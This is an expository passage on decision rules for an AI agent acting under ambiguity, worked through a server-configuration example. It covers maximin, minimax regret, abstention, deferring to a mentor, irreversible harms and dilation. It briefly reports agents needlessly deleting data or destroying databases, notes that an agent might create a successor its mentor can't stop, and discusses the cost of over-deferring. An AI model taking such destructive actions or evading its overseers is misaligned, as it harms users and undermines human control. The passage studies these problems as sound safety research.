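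Another reply is that maximin has a comparable fault. With only A and B, a maximin agent picks B, because its lowest result is 3 and A's is 0. Now suppose a windfall adds 5 to the welfare of both options in state 1. A's lowest result is now 5 and B's is still 3, so the maximin agent switches to A, even though the difference between A and B has not changed in either state. Regret depends only on these differences, so the minimax-regret agent does not switch.

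A Bayesian with a fixed prior avoids both faults, but an agent without a credible prior has to decide which it can better tolerate. Dependence on the list of actions is easier to control if the agent's designers can fix that list in advance, because they cannot fix the gains and losses that affect every option alike.

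## The view that an agent should sometimes withhold the choice

The Bayesian, maximin and minimax-regret rules can produce different decisions from the same server log. Some philosophers and statisticians take this as a sign that the log doesn't support any single decision. They argue that if the evidence doesn't establish whether applying the change is better than leaving the servers alone, the agent shouldn't act as if it does. It could report that both options remain open, keep whatever is already in place, or hand the choice to someone who knows more.

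### Options that the evidence does not rank

The philosophical version of this view starts from a set of probability distributions, as robust Bayesian rules do. But instead of looking for the best option, it removes the options that the evidence rules out and keeps the rest. Two well-known tests for doing this come from the philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley:

- *E-admissibility* (Levi). Keep an option if at least one distribution in the set gives it an expected result as high as that of every other option.
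- *Maximality* (Walley). Keep an option unless some other option has a higher expected result under every distribution in the set.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the tests using bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. Four of its six bets are enough to show how the tests differ.

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Has the highest expected payoff when the chance of heads is | Lowest expected payoff |
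|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 4 | 0 | above 67% | 1.12 |
| Tails | 0 | 4 | below 40% | 1.20 |
| Mixed | 3 | 2 | between 40% and 67% | 2.28 |
| Sure | 2.35 | 2.35 | never | 2.35 |

The heads, tails and mixed bets are E-admissible. The sure bet is not, because at every chance of heads one of the others has a higher expected payoff. But it is maximal, because no single bet beats it across the whole range from 28% to 70%. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that E-admissibility is stricter because an option must do at least as well as all its rivals under a single distribution, whereas maximality allows a different distribution for each rival.

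A maximin agent picks the sure bet. A follower of Levi would count this against maximin, since no belief about the coin that fits the evidence would make that bet the best choice. A follower of Walley could reply that a fixed payoff is attractive because nobody knows the chance of heads.

With only two options, the tests always give the same result, and for the servers both options pass. The results differ once the agent considers splitting the batch. Suppose that running half the servers with the change and half without it lowers welfare by 0.01, because engineers then have to maintain two configurations. Whatever the agent believes about the unseen success rates u and v, either changing every server or changing none has a higher expected result than the split. The split is therefore not E-admissible, but it is maximal, because neither of the other policies beats it in every state. So if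 hedging lowers welfare at all, Levi's test rules out the hedging that minimax regret recommends.

One objection is that the agent must still do something, since tomorrow each server will either have the change or not. D'Adamo (2023), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity*, calls a partial ordering of policies "unsatisfying" when the goal is to select one and implement it. Levi proposed that the agent then choose the E-admissible option with the best guaranteed result. For the coin this is the mixed bet, and for the servers it is leaving them alone. But this brings back the maximin rule for the last and hardest part of the choice.

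The tests are still useful for reporting evidence. Troffaes points out that the set of surviving options shrinks as knowledge improves, whereas maximin usually returns a single option even under complete ignorance. An engineer who receives two options from an agent can see that the log didn't contain enough evidence to choose between them.

In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed another rule, called *inertia*. The agent keeps the status quo unless an alternative has a higher expected result under every distribution in the set. Under inertia, the agent would leave the servers alone, as it would under the health-care rule of keeping the standard treatment. Inertia also protects the agent from wasting resources. An agent that chose freely between unranked options might apply the change and later reverse it, ending up where it started.

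But inertia gives a lot of weight to where the agent happens to start. If the new servers had arrived with the change installed, an inertial agent with the same log would keep it, while a maximin agent would remove it if removal itself had no downside. Nothing in the log justifies treating the two starting points differently. Inertia is easier to defend when the results of the status quo are known, or when switching itself has a large downside or is hard to undo.

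### Declining at a price

Statisticians often treat declining to choose as another option, with its own penalty. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied when a recognition program should reject a case instead of classifying it. Chow's rule is to reject a case if the probability of a mistake is higher than the penalty for rejecting it, with the penalty for a mistake set to 1. If the penalty for rejecting is 0.1, for example, a program that reads handwriting should reject every character that it has more than a 10% chance of misreading. A lower penalty for rejecting leads to more rejections and fewer mistakes. If there are only two possible labels, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so a program should never reject a case when the penalty for rejecting is above 0.5.

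The rule requires a probability of error, which the makers of a handwriting reader can estimate by comparing its output with the true characters. But nobody observes which action would have been right for a server. With the uniform prior, the agent estimates a 43% chance that the change does harm, but nobody can use the log to correct that estimate.

What happens to a case after the agent declines it also matters. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes research on *learning to defer*, where the agent usually hands the case to a human expert whose performance is modeled, from methods where abstaining often means falling back on a default or withholding an intervention. For the servers, the default is to leave them alone, and the log gives only bounds on the result of doing so, whereas the value of deferring to an expert can be easier to estimate.

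### What asking is worth

Suppose the agent passes every server in the new batch to the engineers. If they know as much as they did before, and the new servers resemble the old ones, the share that run will again be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78. If asking costs c per server, welfare is

0.78 − c.

This doesn't depend on u or v. Changing every server, or none, gives some servers an option that nobody tried on them, so the log only bounds the result. But the engineers have already followed their own practice, so the log point-identifies the result of repeating it. The agent can't repeat it alone because it can't see what the engineers saw.

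How low c must be for the agent to ask depends on what it would do otherwise. The Bayesian agent with the uniform prior expects 0.66 from applying the change, so it asks if c is below 0.12, meaning that asking about 100 servers is less bad than 12 failures. The maximin agent can guarantee only 0.42 without asking, so it asks if c is below 0.36.

For the minimax-regret agent, asking has its largest regret if the change would have worked on every server that the engineers left alone. Changing all the servers would then give 0.96, so the regret of asking is 0.18 + c. If the agent may not mix, its best alternative is to change every server, which has a maximum regret of 0.46, so it asks if c is below 0.28. If it may mix, it asks only if c is below about 0.14. Even then, it asks the engineers about roughly 77% of the servers and changes the rest outright, to hedge against the engineers having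 been too cautious.

The costs at which the agents stop asking also depend on what they assume about the engineers:

| Agent | Highest cost, no assumption | Highest cost if engineers chose the better option on average in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Minimax regret, mixing allowed | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Minimax regret, no mixing | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Maximin | 0.36 | 0.36 |

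If the engineers chose the option that was better on average in each group, neither changing every server nor leaving them all alone can do better than their 0.78. If asking them carries no penalty, it is therefore never worse than either policy, whichever state is true. With a penalty of c, it is worse by at most c.

Without the assumption, asking can be worse than not asking, even when it is free. In the invented history in which the engineers had changed the newest servers, asking gives 0.78 and leaving the servers alone gives 0.82. In the history with the troublesome servers, asking gives 0.78 and applying the change gives 0.93. In both histories, the engineers chose the worse option for one of the two groups.

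An agent that only partly trusts its prior falls between the Bayesian and maximin agents. If it puts a weight of 1 − ε on the uniform prior and the remaining ε on the worst distribution, the highest cost it will accept rises from 0.12 at ε = 0 to 0.24 at ε = 0.4 and 0.36 at ε = 1.

These figures are much higher than the fee for an engineer who knows u and v exactly, which would be about 0.07 for the Bayesian agent and nothing for the maximin agent. They are higher because that engineer would only tell the agent which single policy suits the whole batch, while the engineers here decide server by server, using information that the agent lacks.

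### Learning where to abstain

An agent usually sees some features of each case and can act on some cases while abstaining on others. Sawarni and colleagues study how it can learn to do this from a limited log. In their set-up, abstaining earns the average result of the two actions, as tossing a coin would, plus a small bonus p. The better action beats that average by half the size of the effect, so abstaining pays when the effect is smaller than 2p. The agent learns in five steps:

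1. Split the log into two halves.
2. Choose a class of simple policies, such as short decision trees. On the first half, estimate the welfare of each policy and find the one with the highest estimate, the leader. The estimates give extra weight to actions that people seldom took in similar cases.
3. Keep every policy whose estimate is so close to the leader's that chance could explain the difference.
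4. Modify each of these policies so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with the leader.
5. On the second half, choose the modified policy with the highest welfare, counting the bonus.

With high probability, this policy's welfare falls short of that of the best policy that never abstains by at most an amount proportional to

(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (p n κ²).

Here n is the number of cases, d measures how complex the class of policies is, δ is the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails, and κ is the smallest chance that any kind of case had of receiving either action. A hundred times as much data therefore cuts the limit on the shortfall almost a hundredfold, whereas the limit generally falls only about tenfold for an agent that must always choose. The difference arises because small effects take the most data to detect, and an agent that can abstain doesn't have to detect them.

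The comparison favours the abstaining agent because it collects a bonus that the policy it is compared with does not. If nobody available can do better than a coin toss, the bonus doesn't reflect a real gain. Sawarni and colleagues show that the usual slower rate returns when a coin toss replaces each abstention and the bonus is zero.

An agent can also use the method to improve on an existing policy. The agent tries several bonuses, and wherever a learned policy abstains, it follows the existing one. It then tests each combined policy on data it set aside and adopts the first one whose improvement is statistically significant. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the rate of false improvements stayed at or below the intended 5%. With at least 1,000 cases, the method found improvements more often than its rivals did, and the improvements were larger. With 500 or fewer, testing the policy with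 the highest estimated welfare worked better.

All this assumes that no hidden factor influenced both the actions and the outcomes, so the agent abstains because of sampling error, not partial identification. In the server example, it would treat the raw difference of 0.20 as the effect of the change. With a long enough log and a bonus below 0.10, it would apply the change to every server.

One of their results does apply to errors that more data can't remove. Suppose the outcomes the agent will face may differ from those in the log by up to α on average. In the worst case, committing to one action loses α and tossing a coin between the two loses α/2. Guarding against this worst case is equivalent to giving the agent a bonus of α/2 for abstaining, where abstaining means tossing the coin. The agent would then toss a coin for the servers if it thought the outcomes could shift by more than 0.20.

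### Deferring when a hidden factor may be at work

An agent can handle hidden confounding by computing bounds on the effect for each case and deferring whenever the bounds include zero. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) tests this on a standard data set about infant health, with simulated outcomes for both options so that the right choice is known. The researchers hid one variable that affected both treatment and outcome. The error rate among the remaining recommendations fell as the model deferred more cases. Ordinary statistical uncertainty, hidden confounding and a lack of similar cases all mattered for deciding which cases to defer. *B-Learner* (2023) repeats the experiment with another method of estimating the bounds.

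The error rate in these experiments covers only the cases in which the model made a recommendation. A model could make no errors by deferring every case, and the experiments don't show how well an expert would have handled the deferred cases. The rule also ignores how far the bounds extend on each side of zero. If the effect lay between −0.01 and 0.54, the agent would defer even if asking an expert were very expensive.

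For the bounds to exclude zero, the agent usually has to limit how strong the hidden factor could be. Ek and Zachariah (2025), in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, assume that it changes the odds of treatment by a factor of at most Γ. This has a simple meaning for the servers. Of the changed servers, 10% failed, so at most 10% × Γ of the others would have failed with the change. Of the servers left alone, 30% failed, so at least 30% ÷ Γ of the changed ones would have failed without it. For Γ between 1 and 9, the share of working servers is therefore

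- at least 0.96 − 0.06Γ if all are changed;
- at most 0.82 − 0.12/Γ if all are left alone.

The two figures are both 0.78 when Γ is 3. If the hidden factor could not have tripled the odds, the change is certainly better, so the agent applies it. If Γ is 4, the effect lies between −0.07 and about 0.46, so the agent defers.

Below a Γ of 3, changing every server is also better than asking the engineers, even if asking took no time or effort. The engineers' knowledge makes them worth asking, but it also makes their log misleading because it affected which servers they picked. If they had picked servers almost at random, the agent could trust the log and would have little reason to consult them.

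Other methods train a single model that either chooses an action or defers. Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, do this for settings such as healthcare, where a human expert can offset some of the risk from hidden confounding. Past records don't show which cases should have been deferred, so the method has to construct a target for the model to learn.

In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the bounds on each action's outcome to set target probabilities for deferring and for choosing each of the two actions. The probability of deferring rises as the two outcome ranges overlap more, and the positions and widths of the ranges determine the probabilities of the two actions. The paper reports good results on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

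For the servers, the range for leaving them alone lies entirely inside the range for changing them, so an agent trained this way would have a strong reason to defer. But overlap can make the choice look more uncertain than it is. Suppose the agent knew that the change always raises the share of working servers by 0.05. The ranges would be 0.42 to 0.82 without the change and 0.47 to 0.87 with it, which overlap almost completely even though the change is better in every state.

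### Departing from past practice only for a guaranteed gain

Sometimes the agent can continue past practice without asking anyone, because that practice followed a written rule. The log then shows the value of the existing rule, but not what the other action would have done in the same kind of case. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues evaluate a new rule by using the recorded outcomes wherever it agrees with the old one and the worst plausible outcomes wherever it differs. They then choose the rule with the highest resulting value.

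If the assumptions about the missing outcomes hold and the old rule is among the candidates, the new rule can't be worse:

true value of new rule ≥ its worst-case value ≥ worst-case value of old rule = true value of old rule.

This is the population guarantee. With limited data, it holds only with a chosen probability. The agent needs some assumption about the missing outcomes, because otherwise it may have no reason to depart from the old rule.

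Ben-Michael and colleagues give an example of how this caution can forgo benefits. They start with a rule that takes an action only when the score is 10 or more, although the action would help in every case. They assume that success rates change gradually with the score. The safe rule then extends the action to scores of 4 and above, which raises welfare by 2.5%. Taking the action in every case would have raised it by 4.2%. In general, the safe rule's loss compared with the best rule can't exceed a measure of how much the assumptions leave uncertain.

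They also apply the method to a risk assessment for people awaiting trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment scores people on factors such as the current charge, age and earlier convictions, and flags anyone with at least 4 points as at higher risk of committing a new violent crime. In a trial of 1,891 cases, the judge saw the assessment only in cases chosen at random. But the flagging rule never varied, so nobody observed the effect of flagging someone with 3 points or of not flagging someone with 5.

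Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the flag's effect changes only gradually with the number of points, and they rate how bad a violent crime is relative to a flag. If the crime is between 1 and 11 times as bad, the method raises the threshold to 6 points, which cuts the number of people flagged by 95%. If it is 11 times as bad or more, the method keeps the threshold at 4. The data were too noisy to justify any change to the separate recommendation on whether to require cash bail.

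The new threshold depends heavily on how bad a flag is assumed to be compared with a violent crime. The data barely limited what the effect of flagging people with fewer than 4 points could be, so the method could recommend a change only because it counted flagging itself as a harm. Someone who thinks a violent crime is 20 times as bad as a flag would have no guaranteed gain from changing the threshold.

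*Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2026) fills some of the gaps with data from other places. Regions of Colombia used different test scores as the cutoff for student loans, so a student rejected in one region might have qualified in another. The method assumes that differences between regions change only gradually with the score. It considers only cutoffs between the lowest and highest in use, because outside that range no region provides the missing comparison. The recommended cutoffs slightly raise the estimated worst-case rate of enrolment in higher education, even when the total number of eligible students stays the same.

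In the server example, the agent would keep asking the engineers under this approach. Compared with the engineers' 0.78, the worst-case result is 0.42 lower if the agent changes every server and 0.36 lower if it changes none. If asking is free, neither policy guarantees a gain. Unlike the courts or the loan programme, the agent can't apply the existing rule itself, so keeping the baseline takes the engineers' time.

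### When withholding does harm

An agent that treats acting as the only source of risk can hold back too often. Ek and Zachariah want to limit the share of treated patients who suffer side effects without benefiting from the treatment. Their method learns candidate policies on one part of the data and uses the other part to find an upper bound on this share for each policy. It then considers the policies whose upper bound is within the limit and picks the one with the lowest bound on bad outcomes. Under the method's conditions, the limit holds with a chosen probability as long as the hidden factor is no stronger than the assumed Γ.

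One of their examples also shows how such a limit can backfire. Patients are between 30 and 80 years old. Without treatment, 80% fail to recover at every age. With treatment, the failure rate rises from 0% at age 30 to 50% at age 80, so treatment improves the chance of recovery at every age. If the ages are evenly spread and everyone gets the treatment, 25% fail to recover. To bring the failure rate among treated patients down to 20%, a policy that treats the youngest first would have to stop at age 70. But 80% of the untreated patients over 70 would fail to recover, and the overall failure rate would rise to 32%. This may be worthwhile if the side effects are severe, but otherwise withholding the treatment does more harm than good.

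The figure of 0.78 assumes that the engineers still have the information they used before. If the agent's request shows them only what the agent sees, they can't tell the servers apart either. If they then changed 40% of the servers at random, the share of working servers would be 0.396 + 0.24u + 0.24v, which ranges from about 0.40 to 0.88. The maximin agent wouldn't ask such engineers even if asking involved no loss, and neither would the Bayesian agent with the uniform prior. A minimax-regret agent that isn't allowed to mix would still accept a loss of up to about 0.14 to ask them, because their random choices would hedge for it. If the engineers simply approve whatever the agent proposes, asking gives the result of that proposal minus the loss from asking.

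Reviewers can also become overloaded. Suppose, with invented figures, that the success rate of the servers they review falls steadily from 0.78 when they review very few to 0.66 when they review the whole batch. The Bayesian agent already expects 0.66 without asking, so it gains nothing by asking about every server. Asking about half the batch raises the expected success rate to 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.69. The maximin agent would still ask about every server, because even 0.66 is far above the 0.42 it can guarantee alone. So the agents that value asking most are also the most likely to overload their reviewers.

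An agent that asks about every case is useless as a decision maker, since the engineers still make every decision and the results are at best what they achieved without it. The agent also won't learn whether the change works, however many times it asks, because each answer only adds another record of the same kind to the log. It would learn more by asking the engineers to let it try the change on a few randomly chosen servers.

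## Whether mistakes can be undone and decisions repeat

So far we have mostly compared the rules on a single batch of servers. In practice new batches keep arriving, and an engineer can usually remove a configuration change that turns out badly, so some errors are acceptable if the agent learns from them. The case for each rule is different when an agent might wipe the only copy of a database, because it can't undo that mistake.

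### Learning from a divided batch

In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, Manski (2007) extended minimax regret to repeated decisions. Under his *adaptive minimax-regret rule*, the decision maker splits each new group of cases between treatments according to the minimax-regret share, calculated from what it knows at the time. Because it assigns treatments at random, each split is also a randomised trial.

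The share is 54% for the first batch of servers. Suppose the batch has 1,000 servers and the engineers had in fact changed the troublesome ones. The agent applies the change to 540 servers, and about 93% of them run. It leaves the other 460 alone, and about 58% of those run. Before this, the agent knew only that the effect was between −0.46 and 0.54. It now estimates the effect at about 0.35, with a standard error of about 0.025, so it changes every server in the next batch. If the engineers had instead changed the newest hardware, about 66% of the changed servers and 82% of the unchanged ones would run, and the agent would leave the next batch alone. Compared with the best policy, the agent loses 0.16 on the first batch in the first case and 0.09 in the second, and almost nothing on later batches.

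An agent that treats the whole batch alike may never discover its error. In the troublesome-servers history, the maximin agent leaves the first batch alone and sees 58% of it run. The change could still give as little as 0.36, so the agent leaves the next batch alone too, and loses 0.35 on every batch. The Bayesian agent with the uniform prior can keep making the opposite error. In the newest-hardware history, it changes every server and sees 66% run. It still expects only 0.62 from leaving them alone, so it keeps applying a change that does harm.

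Manski observes that wrongly rejecting a drug is often a permanent mistake, because people stop using the drug and produce no more data. Monitoring after approval corrects some wrong approvals. In the server example, the mistake of accepting an option can last just as long if nobody keeps a comparison group.

A Bayesian who looks ahead would leave some servers alone for a trial. Each server left alone lowers expected welfare by 0.04, but knowing u and v raises it by about 0.07 per server in every later batch. The maximin agent has no such reason to experiment, because the information is worth nothing to it.

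The adaptive rule also works when results arrive slowly. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a school district whose students complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school in four years. A new preparatory programme could raise or lower that figure. Each year the district learns whether the first participants have completed another grade, which narrows the bounds on the programme's effect.

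| Years since the programme began | Possible average with the programme | Share of new students enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 grades | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% |

Manski sees it as a merit that the rule never requires one group to sacrifice for later ones. But this also means that the rule isn't designed to learn with the smallest possible loss. Changing 50 of the 1,000 servers would usually be enough to show whether the change helps. If the other 950 can wait a day for the result, a small trial is clearly better than changing 540 at once. If they can't wait, a small trial leaves nearly all the servers unchanged in the meantime, which loses 0.33 on the first batch in the troublesome-servers history.

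The rule also assumes that later batches respond as earlier ones did. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, adds that large fixed costs can justify treating everyone alike, as can the fairness objection to diversification.

### When one mistake spoils everything after it

A mistake that can't be undone can still improve later decisions. Manski describes an imaginary disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If everyone falls ill at once, giving each treatment to half the community saves exactly half. If the disease comes in two waves, splitting the first wave the same way shows which treatment works, and everyone in the second wave survives.

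Learning by trial and error fails when a mistake spoils later cases. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two actions apart beforehand, and if it tries the wrong one, it can no longer switch to the other.

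*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that 75% of the unsafe actions it identified in agents' runs were irreversible. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. Almost all of them were unnecessary for the task, so abstaining in those cases would have lost little.

Even an ordinary Bayesian has a reason to avoid irreversible actions. Suppose the agent must decide about the same servers in two successive weeks, and a trial elsewhere will reveal u and v before the second week. If the change is permanent, applying it now gives an expected total of 0.66 + 0.66 = 1.32. Waiting gives 0.62 + 0.73 = 1.35, because the agent can use the trial's results in the second week. If the change were removable, applying it now would give 0.66 + 0.73 = 1.39, so the agent waits only because the change is irreversible.

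Some developers' instructions go further. The specification of intended behaviour used in *SIGMA* (2026) tells a model to accept "a worse expected outcome in exchange for a reduction in variance" where harm may be irreversible. The reason given is that people can usually return to a missed opportunity but not undo a catastrophe. The instruction is sensible if the model's probabilities are unreliable. The case for it is weaker when the opportunity won't return either, as with the first wave of x-pox, where withholding treatment is also fatal.

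### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent for environments that may contain traps. It considers a large set of *world-models*, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from its actions. It also has a *mentor*, who may be a person or a program known to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

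1. It updates the probabilities of the world-models by Bayes' rule and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%.
2. It finds the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.
3. It draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the result beats its own plan's worst case by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor choose the action. It also does so if every plan has a worst case of zero.

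The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as the deletion of a company's last backup. The designers need not list these events or even have thought of them. For any such event that is not too complex to detect, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The number c compares w with the prior probability of a twin model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

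Until the event happens, no data can distinguish the true model from its twin, just as no data could distinguish the theory of actual harm from the theory of recorded harm while the recording worked. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the twin among its models. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses another action or defers to the mentor.

The threshold β may have to be very close to 1. If w and c are both 0.01 and the designers tolerate a 5% chance of failure, β must be at least 0.999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which would in practice raise the probability of the true model.

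They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero over time. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of ½, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

These results require the true environment to be among the agent's models, the actual rewards to stay above some positive minimum, and the mentor to avoid the catastrophe. The theorem applies to harmless first events as well as harmful ones, so a very pessimistic agent would also avoid installing a useful program for the first time unless the mentor did it.

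The agent is a mathematical ideal that would have to update the probabilities of an enormous set of programs, then search all possible plans for the one with the best worst case. Cohen and Hutter say this is tractable only when the set of models is very simple. Their performance results also hold only in the limit, so we can't tell from them how many questions the mentor will have to answer.

Recent work has the same difficulty. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor, who can then shut it down, as soon as a simply described bad event first occurs. But no computer can run the agent exactly, and its guarantees depend on the mentors never causing the event. The handover may also come too late, for instance if the agent has already created a successor that the mentor can't stop.

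### Asking for help in unfamiliar cases

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the set of world-models with an assumption about similar situations. In each round, the agent sees an input, such as a description of a server, and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent never observes this probability and learns only from the mentor's answers.

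The goal is to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the chance of getting through every round safely. Even a tiny average error can be disastrous, because an agent with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. Regret here means the mentor's chance of surviving all the rounds minus the agent's, and the aim is for it to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

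The assumption about similarity is called *local generalization*. Let x be the present input and x′ an earlier one. Using the mentor's action for x′ in place of the mentor's action for x may change the payoff by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant that the agent needn't know. If an engineer restarted a server at 91% memory use, for example, doing the same at 92% should be almost as safe.

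This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, an agent's regret can approach 1, the largest possible value. They divide the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, L is 1, and the agent has asked about a few hundred sections. Each wrong guess then carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. But the agent guesses wrong about half a million times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million, whereas the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

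The agent can succeed if it also knows that the mentor follows a policy from a class that is simple enough to learn. One example is the class of rules that restart a server when its memory use passes some fixed level. (Technically, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the inputs are not too concentrated. Both measure how many patterns of choices the class can produce.)

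The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and lowers the weights of the policies that would have chosen differently. In each round it picks a policy according to the weights, but follows it only if the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough case. Otherwise it asks. The weights make mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits their size. As the number of rounds grows, total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks both approach zero.

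In the 2025 sequel, the agent must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. Some situations may be impossible to leave, and nobody resets the agent. Regret is now the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus the reward the agent earns. If the mentor would have reached Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, its regret grows with every step. Plaut and colleagues divide regret into the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor would and the loss from acting worse within a situation. They show that a method with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe limits both.

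Over T steps, regret and the number of questions each grow no faster than about

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Since the exponent is below 1, the average loss per step and the rate of asking both fall towards zero.

However, they may fall very slowly. With one dimension, a million steps give a figure of about 32,000, or 3% of the steps. With ten dimensions, the figure is about 530,000, or 53%, and halving that share would take about four million times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to judge distances between situations perfectly, and nobody has a reliable general way to detect unfamiliar situations.

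The method also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant to the mentor's choice, which isn't true under hidden confounding. In the server example, the engineers could tell servers apart but the agent couldn't, so after one answer it might treat all the other servers as familiar and copy that answer to the whole batch. The method suits an agent that has the mentor's information but lacks the mentor's judgment, while an agent that lacks the information should keep asking.

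### When learning more seems to make things worse

In the Ellsberg urn example, the worst-case agent abandoned its plan after an observation. One cause of such reversals is *dilation*, in which an observation widens the range of probabilities an agent considers. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) cites an example by Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second result may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is one half. After seeing the first result, the agent can say only that this probability lies between 0 and 1, because the second toss might always match the first or always differ from it.

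The same can happen with servers. Suppose a trial found that 60% of servers work with a change. Without it, 50% work, among old and new servers alike. Half the servers are old, but the trial didn't record which. The change is better for a server of unknown age. If the agent then reads a label marking the server as old, the change's success rate for that server could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. This is because the change might work on every new server and only 20% of old ones, or the reverse. A "new" label gives the same range.

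A maximin agent that updates in this way changes a server if it hasn't read the label and leaves it alone if it has, whichever age the label shows. On a batch with equal numbers of each age, it gets 0.60 without the labels and 0.50 with them. If it foresees this, it should give up as much as 0.10 per server to avoid reading the labels. If it plans in advance to change every server, it abandons the plan after reading the first label, which is called *time inconsistency*. Someone could therefore stop the agent from changing the servers by showing it their labels.

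An agent that uses minimax regret has a milder version of the problem. After reading a label, it puts the effect between −0.3 and 0.5 and changes 62.5% of the servers, which gives 0.56. A Bayesian whose prior treats the two ages alike gets 0.60 either way.

One reply is that dilation itself is reasonable. The trial measures how the change works on average and provides little information about old servers in particular, so the wider range accurately reflects what the agent knows about the server it is handling. The problem comes from applying a worst-case rule to each label separately.

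Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict by imagining a bookie who chooses a distribution from the agent's set to make the agent do badly. If the bookie must choose before anyone reads the label, the agent should stick to its plan and change every server. If the bookie can choose after that, the agent should update and leave the servers alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007), an earlier version of their work, also identifies exactly when the best worst-case plan ignores an observation.

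For a batch with equal numbers of old and new servers, the earlier choice is the better model. The trial found a 60% success rate overall, so the change can't fail on most servers of both ages, and gains on one age offset losses on the other. If the agent will only manage old servers, nothing offsets the losses, and the wider range applies. An agent therefore needs to know whether it is deciding about one case or choosing a policy for many.

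Another remedy is to enlarge the set until the plan and the later choice agree. If every observation is possible, they always agree when the set is *rectangular*, meaning that it includes every combination of the beliefs the agent might hold after each observation. For the servers, the agent would have to allow for the change working on only 20% of old servers and only 20% of new ones, a combination the trial has already ruled out. The agent would be consistent, but it would leave every server alone from the start and get 0.50.

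An agent can also commit to its original plan, or use the infra-Bayesian update, which still accounts for the cases that an observation has ruled out. Committing is the simplest remedy if the plan already covered the new information. If something unforeseen happens, the agent needs a new plan.

### Many copies with the same log

Engineers at a company will vary somewhat in their decisions, but copies of one AI agent that read the same log and follow the same fixed rule will all make the same choice. Suppose 1,000 copies each manage one database, with the bounds from the server example, and the change has the same effect on every database. If all the copies apply the change and it does harm, they make the same mistake 1,000 times, so the average over many copies is no safer than a single decision.

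Randomising helps only if each copy makes its own draw. The table shows the average regret per database in the two extreme states.

| Arrangement | Databases changed | Regret if the change lowers welfare by 0.46 | Regret if it raises welfare by 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy applies the change | 1,000 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Each copy draws separately, with a 54% chance of applying it | About 540 | About 0.25 | About 0.25 |
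| All copies follow one shared draw | 1,000 or none | 0.46 or 0 | 0 or 0.54 |

A shared random draw has the same expected regret as separate draws, but either every database gets the change or none does. Copies that use the same random seed could share a draw by accident. A coordinator could instead assign the change to exactly 540 databases.

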